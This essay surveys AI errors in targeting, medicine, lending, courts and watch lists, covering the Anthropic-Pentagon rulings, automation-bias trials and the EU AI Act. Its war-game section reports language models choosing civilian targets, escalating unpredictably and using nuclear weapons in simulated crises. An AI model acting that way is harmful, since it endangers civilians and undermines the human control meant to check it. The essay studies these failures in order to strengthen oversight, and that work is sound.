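In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She called the evidence behind the government's actions "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports her findings that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. It blocks the wider penalties, such as telling military contractors to end unrelated business with the company, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

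The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had ample support for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a security risk, Bot Mutiny reports. The same court had refused to suspend the security-risk label in April. In that decision, it weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

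Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

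The two court decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but may not punish Anthropic's other business. Neither court had to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the move against Anthropic, and published part of the wording. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

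The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract is weaker than Anthropic's limit. It forbids only what other rules already forbid, and the 2023 directive requires human judgement, which is not the same as human control. OpenAI says a looser update to the directive would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the 2023 version by date.

OpenAI also says there is a technical barrier, because its models run only in data centres and a fully autonomous drone would need one on board. That would prevent a drone that has lost its radio link from using the model, but it would be less of an obstacle to the arrangement CSIS describes, in which central software selects targets and sends orders to many drones.

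### Language models in simulated conflicts

Amodei's statement gives no figures to support the claim that models are too unreliable. The published tests come from war games, and the most relevant one covered the choice of targets.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as the decision-makers, and counted how often they chose civilian targets. All three models chose civilian targets, and they accepted more civilian casualties in later turns than in earlier ones. These choices are failures of judgement rather than hallucinations. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90.

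Other researchers have studied whether models make conflicts worse. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models each play all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 turns. The countries could choose from 27 actions, ranging from waiting to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated in hard-to-predict ways, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them.

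Such results are poor evidence of what a model would do in a command post. A model may treat the exercise as a game, and the designers decide which actions are available and how to describe them. Most of these studies also have no human players, so they can't show that officers would do better. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly in their choice of individual actions.

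The tests give some support to Anthropic's caution, mainly because behaviour varied so much between models and between runs. They don't measure the error rate of a current model on real intelligence files, and they include neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2.

### Would a more accurate machine save civilians?

A 2018 American government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Frightened or exhausted soldiers shoot at the wrong people. A machine can wait to be fired on before it fires, because its loss costs only money, and it can record everything it detected for later investigators. If software did make fewer mistakes than people, an army that refused on principle to use it would kill civilians it could have spared.

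Suppose officers working alone misidentify 20 targets in 1,000 and the software misidentifies 10. Replacing the officers with the software would halve the errors, but if officers reviewed the software's choices and caught even half of its mistakes, only five would remain. The software's greater accuracy is therefore a reason to use it, but it justifies removing the officers only when their review adds nothing or takes too long. The case for automation is strong for a ship under missile attack, which has seconds to respond, and much weaker for a strike on a building.

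Some people would object to delegation even if the machine never made a mistake. They believe a person must make the decision to kill and answer for it, and that letting a machine sort people into targets treats them as objects. A soldier can also hold back when an attack would be legal but pointless or cruel. Delegation may also leave nobody to convict if a machine picks the wrong target and everyone involved acted in good faith, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge.

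The problem of responsibility isn't unique to machines, since honest human mistakes often go unpunished too. Even when no one is punished, a state can still owe compensation. The moral objection doesn't depend on error rates, so no test could resolve it, but it has little force when the target is an incoming missile rather than a person. Similarly, the directive's exceptions for supervised autonomous defences cover only attacks on objects.

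### The Red Cross and the United Nations

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has asked states for a treaty that would ban, first, autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain and, second, autonomous weapons that target people. It wants limits on the types of target other autonomous weapons may attack and on how long, over how wide an area and in what situations they may operate, with a person able to step in. A weapon controlled by a current language model would probably fall under the first ban, because agents' behaviour varied so much when Rabanser and colleagues repeated or reworded a task. The Red Cross also holds that software which advises commanders should support human judgement and not replace it.

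States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. A group of government experts has been negotiating a draft text, and in September 2025, 42 states said the draft was enough to begin formal negotiations. The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The forum works by consensus, so a single state can block a binding rule. The United States doesn't support a ban.

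The draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. Even if every state accepted that wording, it would not cover software that recommends a target to an officer, however quickly the officer approves it.

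## Whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

A doctor who accepts a diagnosis, a lawyer who signs a brief and an officer who approves a target are supposed to catch the model's mistakes. Researchers test this safeguard by planting errors in the advice and measuring how often people make the wrong decision. The results are mostly discouraging, even for professionals with training in AI.

### Doctors and planted errors

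*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to judge their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

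Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for the top diagnosis.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the share of correct diagnoses in the affected cases by about 37 percentage points (2 × 18.3).

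The comparison group received correct advice, which may have helped those doctors and widened the gap. The trial therefore can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. Doctors who received flawed advice did not make up for the model's mistakes with their own judgement.

An experiment on mammograms shows how much experience helps radiologists catch wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

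| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment did not use a real product. Its suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and few hospitals would buy a product with that error rate.

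### Criminal cases, loans and police work

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating for the third case was always wrong. Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the rating, 66.2% reached the verdict the statements supported, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first.

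When the software asked the 150 people to confirm or change the wrong rating, 25 kept it, 58 changed it to the right answer, and 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, although the evidence clearly pointed one way. The wrong advice mostly made people unsure. An organisation that counted only overrides would have counted those 67 as successes.

The participants were members of the public, not judges, but officials who use such software may be just as deferential. The experiment imitated RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The software doesn't display that 18% figure, so the officials probably don't know it.

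Lending staff made a different mistake in a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers recruited 1,411 banking and personnel staff in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose between pairs of loan applicants and the personnel staff between pairs of job applicants, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant performed. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a statistical model, in either a "fair" version or one that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans.

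Participants given the discriminatory version of the AI followed it as readily as others followed the fair version, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants without AI favoured women, while those with the discriminatory version favoured men.

They ignored much of the AI's useful advice, though, while still absorbing some of the bias. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following either version of the AI.

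There is less evidence from intelligence and military work. The closest comes from police in London. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that they judged matches from a live face-recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Those officers were checking photographs, which is easier than deciding whether an intercepted message describes a real plot.

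### Why people miss the errors

Fluent writing is one likely reason reviewers miss a model's errors. In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), FDA researchers Granstedt, Kc and colleagues define hallucinations as errors that are plausible to the user. They warn that a device could harm more patients while making fewer serious errors, because plausible errors get past the usual safeguards. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes language models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. They wrote judgments that at first looked valid even to the jury, but some cited statutes that did not exist, and every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions.

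That doesn't prove that fluent writing itself makes people defer more. *Augmentation or erosion?* called the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong ratings that came without any persuasive text.

Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 40 outputs a day from a model that errs once in 200, or about once a working week. If the reviewer misses half of the errors, they notice one about every two weeks, and the model seems to make half as many errors as it does. The experiments can't show how people cope with a model that is nearly always right, because between a quarter and a half of the outputs they used were wrong.

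Reviewers check less thoroughly under time pressure, as with the Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. The Veeva registration for the Pakistani trial also lists tiredness on long shifts among the likely causes of automation bias. But the doctors in that trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

The reviewers in these experiments also saw the full case. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary can't discover what it left out, such as the date on an old target entry, however long they spend. Experiments that provide all the evidence may therefore make review look more effective than it is where people approve summaries.

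Reviewers may also lose the skill they need over the years. Green cites older research on automation in which people's abilities declined after machines took over part of their work. The experiments with planted errors were too short to detect such a decline, so it is a reasonable worry about language models but not an established effect.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a more encouraging clinical trial, in which researchers checked whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers had not planted errors, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

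### When review adds errors

Reviewers can also change a right answer to a wrong one. If d is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils, then

e_h = e_m × (1 − d) + (1 − e_m) × s

where e_m and e_h are the error rates before and after review. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the errors and spoils 2% of the right answers. With a model that errs in 10% of cases, review lowers the error rate to 6.8%. With a model that errs in 1%, the same reviewer raises it to about 2.5%. Review reduces the number of errors only if the model's error rate is above roughly 4%, though below that it can still reduce the harm if the errors it catches are the serious ones.

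An August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* similarly argued that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, according to Medical Economics' account. This is likely when reviewers can only second-guess the model using the same information. It may not be true when people and the model miss different things, as they did in the NOHARM trial of treatment plans.

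### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the GDPR does. Others require that officials keep their discretion, or that their involvement be "meaningful". He argues that little evidence supports any of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They follow bad advice, and they often make decisions worse when they override the algorithm. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

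Green's larger objection is that oversight rules lead people to accept faulty systems. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that this is contradictory. A court has no reason to use a score that may not change any decision, and if the score does change decisions, its accuracy matters even though a judge makes the final decision.

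*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 7,651 people judged the fairness of decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. They considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a person's. The gap disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only shrank. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token reviewer makes a bad system look fair.

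Human oversight also gives managers and suppliers someone to blame. After a false face-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had made a serious mistake, but the chief and the suppliers had put a tool with that error rate into use.

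It is fairer to blame a lawyer who files invented citations than an analyst who must approve summaries without seeing the reports behind them. The lawyer, unlike the analyst, chose the tool, had access to the sources and could have left the citations out.

Much of Green's evidence also concerns risk scores, which a reviewer can't check against a source, whereas a language model often makes claims that can be checked, such as a patient's temperature or a quotation from a judgment. Even with risk scores, reviewers sometimes catch mistakes. Green notes that staff using a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

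He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that their form of oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions generally, but he accepts that a trustworthy algorithm can make most or all of the decisions in a task that needs little discretion. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) reaches a related conclusion about courts under the EU AI Act: overseeing high-risk systems is too big a task for individual judges alone.

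### Review designed to catch errors

The simplest improvement is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and doctors deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation first. But Agudo and colleagues found that deciding first helps less when people can reconsider after seeing a wrong rating. Participants who judged first were right 66.2% of the time before they saw the rating and 43.2% of the time afterwards. The group that saw the rating first scored 34.2% at the same step, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

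An organisation should therefore record the reviewer's first judgement and send disagreements with the model to a second person, because the first reviewer may defer to the model. This takes more work than a single review, but the second person only has to examine the disputed cases.

Warnings can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained to use AI advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on its average rating from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

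The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. A traffic light would also be falsely reassuring if all the models made the same mistake, as models and doctors often did in the Polish primary-care cases.

Showing reviewers the model's reasons is less promising. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a small lending experiment in which people followed correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones, but became worse at telling the two apart when the software added predicted outcomes as an explanation. A source such as a bank statement can contradict the model, while the model's own explanation usually supports its recommendation. There is less experimental evidence that sources help, but without them a reviewer has nothing to check a factual claim against.

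An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch a model's errors by planting some. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose doing this routinely, using healthcare as their example, but do not report a trial. A hospital would have to ensure that no planted error reached a patient. It would also need to plant many errors, because by the 3/n rule a team that catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing up to 10%.

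Override rates are relatively easy to collect, but a low rate may only mean that the model makes few errors. The rate becomes useful when the organisation checks samples of both overrides and agreements and counts how many were right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing agreements in this way.

### Conditions for useful review

A reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the model, such as the original scan, bank statement, judgment or intercepted message. The reviewer also has to be able to search the whole record, because the passages the model picks out may not include the one that contradicts its conclusion.

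Reviewers need enough time to read that evidence. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can do 48 in an eight-hour day. A manager who assigns 200 cases a day leaves most of them without a proper check, and would do better to choose openly which ones get a full review.

Reviewers also need the authority to override the model, and overriding it should not be harder than agreeing with it. Allegheny County has required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, which may deter careless changes but also makes agreeing easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking reviewers for reasons whether they agree or override. Formal authority may not be enough, since the staff Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

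Reviewers have complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right. Without that feedback, a reviewer can repeat the same mistake for years. A hospital can send confirmed diagnoses back to the doctors who reviewed the model's advice, and a lender can send its reviewers repayment records for the loans it approved. With a watch-list nomination, no one may ever find out whether it was correct, so deliberately planting errors in the model's output may be the only way to show analysts what they missed.

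## The domains compared by harm, checking, appeal and tolerable error

The five uses differ in how much harm an error does, how easily someone can check for it, whether and how soon it is discovered, and what the person harmed can do afterwards. A watch-list analyst may never learn that a nomination was wrong, while a lawyer who cites an invented case may hear about it from opposing counsel within weeks. In the table, the costs of checking are rough estimates, and the error rates are for language models only.

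| Use | Typical error | Who bears it | Can it be undone? | Who can notice it | Cost of checking one output | Redress | Best measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A missing test or treatment | The patient | Often, if someone catches it early | The clinician, or a patient who doesn't recover | 10–15 minutes of a clinician's time | Second opinion, complaint, negligence claim | Potential severe harm in 2.9% of written cases |
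| Loans | A misread figure, or a worse offer because of race | The applicant, or the lender if it makes a bad loan | Mostly, but the applicant may have lost the house | The applicant, if the letter shows the figures used | Under a minute for a figure, half an hour for a recommendation | Reasons, reconsideration, complaint; human review in the EU | None public for lending decisions |
| Court submissions | An invented case, or a false account of a real one | The client, the other side and the court | Usually, before the judge rules | The other side, the judge or anyone with a legal database | Seconds to find a case, up to an hour to read it | Corrected filing, appeal | 17% of answers from a legal research tool |
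| Watch lists | A stale or unsupported claim about a person | The listed person, or the public if the list misses an attacker | The name can come off, but lost years don't come back | Officials who can read the original reports | Ten minutes or more per file | A complaint, usually without seeing the evidence | None public |
| Targeting | An old record that looks current | The people at the site | No | Analysts before the strike, investigators after it | About half an hour per building | At most an inquiry or compensation | None public |

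The two percentages measure different things, so they can't show whether models are safer in medicine or in law. The medical figure is the share of cases in which following the best system's advice could have caused severe harm. The legal figure dates from 2024 and comes from a test that included deliberately misleading questions. The mortgage experiments measured unequal treatment, not how often the model was wrong about who would repay. "None public" means that outsiders can't see a figure, though an agency may have one.

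### What the cost rule would permit

Under the cost rule, an organisation can skip review when the errors that review would prevent cost less than the review itself. Dividing both sides of the rule by the loss L gives

e_m − e_h < c ÷ L

The left-hand side is how much review would reduce the error rate. The right-hand side is the largest reduction the organisation can acceptably forgo by not reviewing.

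The costs in the next two examples are stipulated to show the arithmetic and don't come from any real lender or court. Suppose it costs $50 to review a loan decision and an uncaught error causes a loss of $5,000. The limit is

$50 ÷ $5,000 = 1%

so the lender should automate if its reviewers would cut the error rate by less than one percentage point. Now suppose it costs $5 to check a citation and an uncaught error costs $10,000. The limit is

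$5 ÷ $10,000 = 0.05%

or one citation in 2,000. The limit for citations is 20 times as strict, although the loss is only twice as large. The rest of the difference comes from the cheaper check, since the less a check costs, the harder it is to justify skipping it.

If reviewers catch every error, these limits apply directly to the model's error rate. By the 3/n rule, the lender would then need about 300 error-free decisions to show that its model was good enough, and the lawyer would need about 6,000 error-free citations. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the limits double to 2% and 0.1%. An organisation with a weak review should try to improve it before using the higher limit to justify dropping the review.

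A $5 check might confirm that a case exists and contains the quoted words. Reading the judgment to see whether it supports the argument takes longer. If that costs $50 and the loss is still $10,000, the limit is 0.5%. The 17% in the table is two years old and counts whole answers rather than single citations, but it is so far above 0.5% that a lawyer would need strong new evidence before leaving the judgments unread. A lender has no published error rate to use, so it can't apply the rule until it has tested the model on its own cases.

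### Where the rule breaks down

The cost rule works for an organisation that bears the whole cost of its mistakes, such as a company that sorts its own post. In most of these uses, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the choice of model. Suppose the $5,000 loss comes from refusing a good applicant. The lender loses $500 in profit, and the applicant loses $4,500 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. A lender that counts only its own loss gets a limit of $50 ÷ $500, or 10%. It would skip a review that could have prevented nine wrong refusals in every 100 cases.

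A security agency has a similar incentive to list too many people. It faces a public inquiry if it leaves out someone who later carries out an attack, but listing an innocent person usually brings only a complaint from someone who can't see the evidence. Fines and compensation can make the organisation bear part of the loss, but only when the victim or a regulator can find the error.

The rule also assumes that the harm from one error doesn't depend on errors elsewhere. Suppose a good applicant has a 5% chance of a wrong refusal at each of three lenders. If the lenders err independently, the chance that all three refuse is

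0.05³ = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. If all three use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 5%, or one in 20. Each lender's error rate is the same in both situations, so none of them would see a reason to change its calculation. But a wrong refusal now does far more harm, because the applicant has nowhere else to go.

The same thing can happen inside one organisation. A clerk who misreads a payslip affects one applicant, while a model that misreads one employer's payslips can affect every applicant who works there. One advantage of repeated errors is that an organisation with good records can find all the affected cases and correct them together.

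Averages can also hide how unequally a model treats people. An error rate of 1% could consist of 0.5% for nine-tenths of applicants and 5.5% for the other tenth:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

A lender can deal with this by measuring the error rate for each group and setting a maximum for each, as Lonkar proposes for critical items. Other duties don't depend on error rates. An American lender owes each applicant it refuses an accurate reason, and it can't excuse a false one by showing that 99.9% of its letters are right. A defendant is entitled to a lawyer who has checked the cases cited in the brief. The cost rule can help an organisation find the cheapest way to meet such a duty, but not decide whether the duty applies.

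Military targeting raises a further problem because the rule requires a price for each death. Governments price small risks to life when they decide, for example, whether a crash barrier is worth building, but those risks are spread among road users, who also benefit from the road. The law of war doesn't let a commander treat the people in a building this way. The duty to verify a target depends on what is feasible, not on a price for the civilians who might die.

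The rule of proportionality doesn't set a tolerable rate of mistaken strikes, because it covers attacks on military objectives, not on a school that planners have mistaken for a barracks. A commander therefore can't decide in advance to accept ten mistaken strikes in exchange for a thousand fast ones.

For buildings, the cost rule would seldom justify skipping a check anyway. If comparing satellite images cost $50 and a mistaken strike did only $1 million of harm, the comparison would be worthwhile if it prevented more than one mistaken strike per 20,000 comparisons. The law and the rule are more likely to conflict when a check is expensive and rarely finds anything, because the law still requires the check if it is feasible.

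### How the EU AI Act sorts these uses

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to all five domains, except for the uses it excludes. It classifies AI systems mainly by purpose, and most of its duties apply to those it calls high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it has a purpose listed in the Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable updated in October 2026.

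| Use | Treatment under the Act | Main duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Medical software that needs outside certification | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | High-risk, except for fraud detection | 2 December 2027 |
| Tools that help judges research or apply the law | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Tools that help lawyers write submissions | Not in the high-risk category for courts | No date |
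| Police profiling in investigations, risk assessment of travellers and visa applicants | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems used exclusively for the military, defence or national security | Outside the Act | No date |

The dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The duties for listed purposes had been due to begin on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards explaining how companies can comply were late and national authorities weren't ready. By October, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

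#### A human reviewer does not change the class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would keep a system in the high-risk class even if a human reviewer is added, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. The Act differs here from the GDPR's limits on automated decisions and the American exemption for medical software, which both depend partly on a person's involvement. The Commission's approach partly answers Green's objection that a token reviewer can make a faulty system acceptable.

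A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. A company also can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several programs. Suppose one model reads an applicant's payslips, a second program computes a credit score and a third writes the recommendation. If their combined output materially influences the decision, the European Commission would treat them as one high-risk system. This is sensible, because a misread payslip can cause a wrong refusal even if the other two programs work correctly.

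The credit category covers people, not companies. It excludes a system that judges a company from its accounts, even when the lender also checks the owner's credit to back the company's loan. A hallucinated debt could still harm that owner.

The category for courts doesn't cover tools for lawyers, who are responsible for most of the known errors. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in its summary of the draft that these tools fall outside the category because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. The distinction can be defended, since a judge's order, unlike a lawyer's brief, takes effect at once. An ordinary chatbot on a court clerk's computer is harder to classify because classification depends on the purpose the provider intended.

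In police and border work, the Act can cover one use of a piece of software and not another. If a police force used a language model to profile suspects from their messages, the system would be high-risk under the Act. If an intelligence service used it only for national security, the Act wouldn't apply. Software built for an army comes under the Act if a police force later adopts it. The military exclusion removes the Act's duties on testing and oversight, but the law of war and national laws still apply.

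#### Accuracy and oversight

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. A hospital or a lender could therefore compare products by their stated accuracy. But the Act sets no maximum error rate, so the hospital or lender would still have to decide how much error its patients or applicants could bear.

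Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, although the trial of doctors trained to use AI in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone isn't enough. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

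Providers in the five domains are not yet bound by any of these duties. Even after the new dates, a system already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A scoring program that never changes could stay exempt for years. Language models change often, and companies may argue over whether a new model inside an old product counts as a significant design change.

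Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Loan applicants already have rights under the GDPR.

The rules for medical devices may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggested moving them to a part of the Act where most of its duties don't apply directly. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, quotes the proposed wording in its response. The July amendment moved machinery to that part but not medical devices. It also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product laws that protect people equally well can apply instead of the Act's duties.

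### What the developers' own policies forbid

Until those duties begin, the developers' terms of use are in some respects stricter than the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict high-stakes decisions without human involvement, but they differ on what the human must do.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions "without human review" in sensitive areas, including credit, medicine, law, migration, policing and national security. They also bar companies from offering tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They don't specify how long a review should take or what the reviewer must see.

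Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires that, before anyone acts on a high-risk recommendation, a qualified person "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The person affected must also know that AI produced it. These rules cover diagnosis, treatment, legal advice, credit and immigration status. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. In an earlier announcement, *Usage Policy Update*, Anthropic said the requirements applied only to outputs that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current rules apply to anyone who uses its models for a high-risk recommendation.

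Anthropic allows some decisions without review that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. The exception makes sense where a wrong approval costs the organisation money and a wrong refusal leaves someone without care. It doesn't include credit, and a loan can hurt a borrower who can't repay it.

The policy also exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. This exemption is a weakness because a reviewer who reads only a summary can't see what it left out. The Commission's draft guidelines are better because they count every component that materially influences the outcome.

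Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is shorter and looser. It bans automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights "without human supervision" in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Supervision could mean watching the system's overall performance without reading each case. Google may also make exceptions when the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

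The policies differ most on security work:

| Developer | Police and intelligence | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Needs the company's approval and human review of high-stakes actions | Needs approval and must preserve human judgement over the use of force |
| Anthropic | Bans making or suggesting decisions to investigate, arrest or charge people | Bans battlefield management and weapons targeting |
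| Google | Bans tracking people without their consent | Not mentioned |

Anthropic's bans are the strictest in the table, but the company can agree to different terms with government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. Without such terms, its current policy would appear to rule out the targeting work that Claude reportedly supported in Maven. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to particular partners. The terms that matter for military and intelligence customers are therefore in individual contracts, most of which the public can't read.

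Even the public rules are hard to enforce. A developer can monitor how customers use its model, but it can't easily tell whether a loan officer opened the applicant's file or only clicked "approve". Suspending a customer that breaks the rules doesn't give the applicant a new decision. None of the three policies binds a company that runs another developer's open model on its own computers.

### Outside checks are weakest where errors do the most harm

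A model's errors are easiest to catch in court, because checking is public and takes little effort, and the other side gains by exposing a mistake. The 2,334 cases on Charlotin's list are partly a result of these checks. They don't show that language models are less reliable in court than elsewhere, because a hallucination in a secret file would never reach such a list.

For the same reason, the lack of any confirmed hallucination in a watch-list nomination or a target file is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the people who could recognise a false statement can't see it. The harm is also much greater than a fine or a delayed hearing.

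Medicine and lending fall in between, since a patient's decline or a refusal letter can reveal some errors but not others.

The rules tend to widen these differences. The AI Act will require providers of credit-scoring systems to state how accurate those systems are, but it doesn't apply to targeting systems built only for an army. Providers must register most of the listed high-risk systems in an EU database, but the entries for police and border systems go into a section the public can't see. Developers publish rules for doctors and lenders and negotiate separate ones with defence ministries.

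Governments have good reasons for secrecy, but they could let inspectors with security clearance compare a sample of the model's summaries with the original reports, plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and publish only the error and detection rates. Neither the AI Act nor any of the three developers' published policies requires this for military systems.
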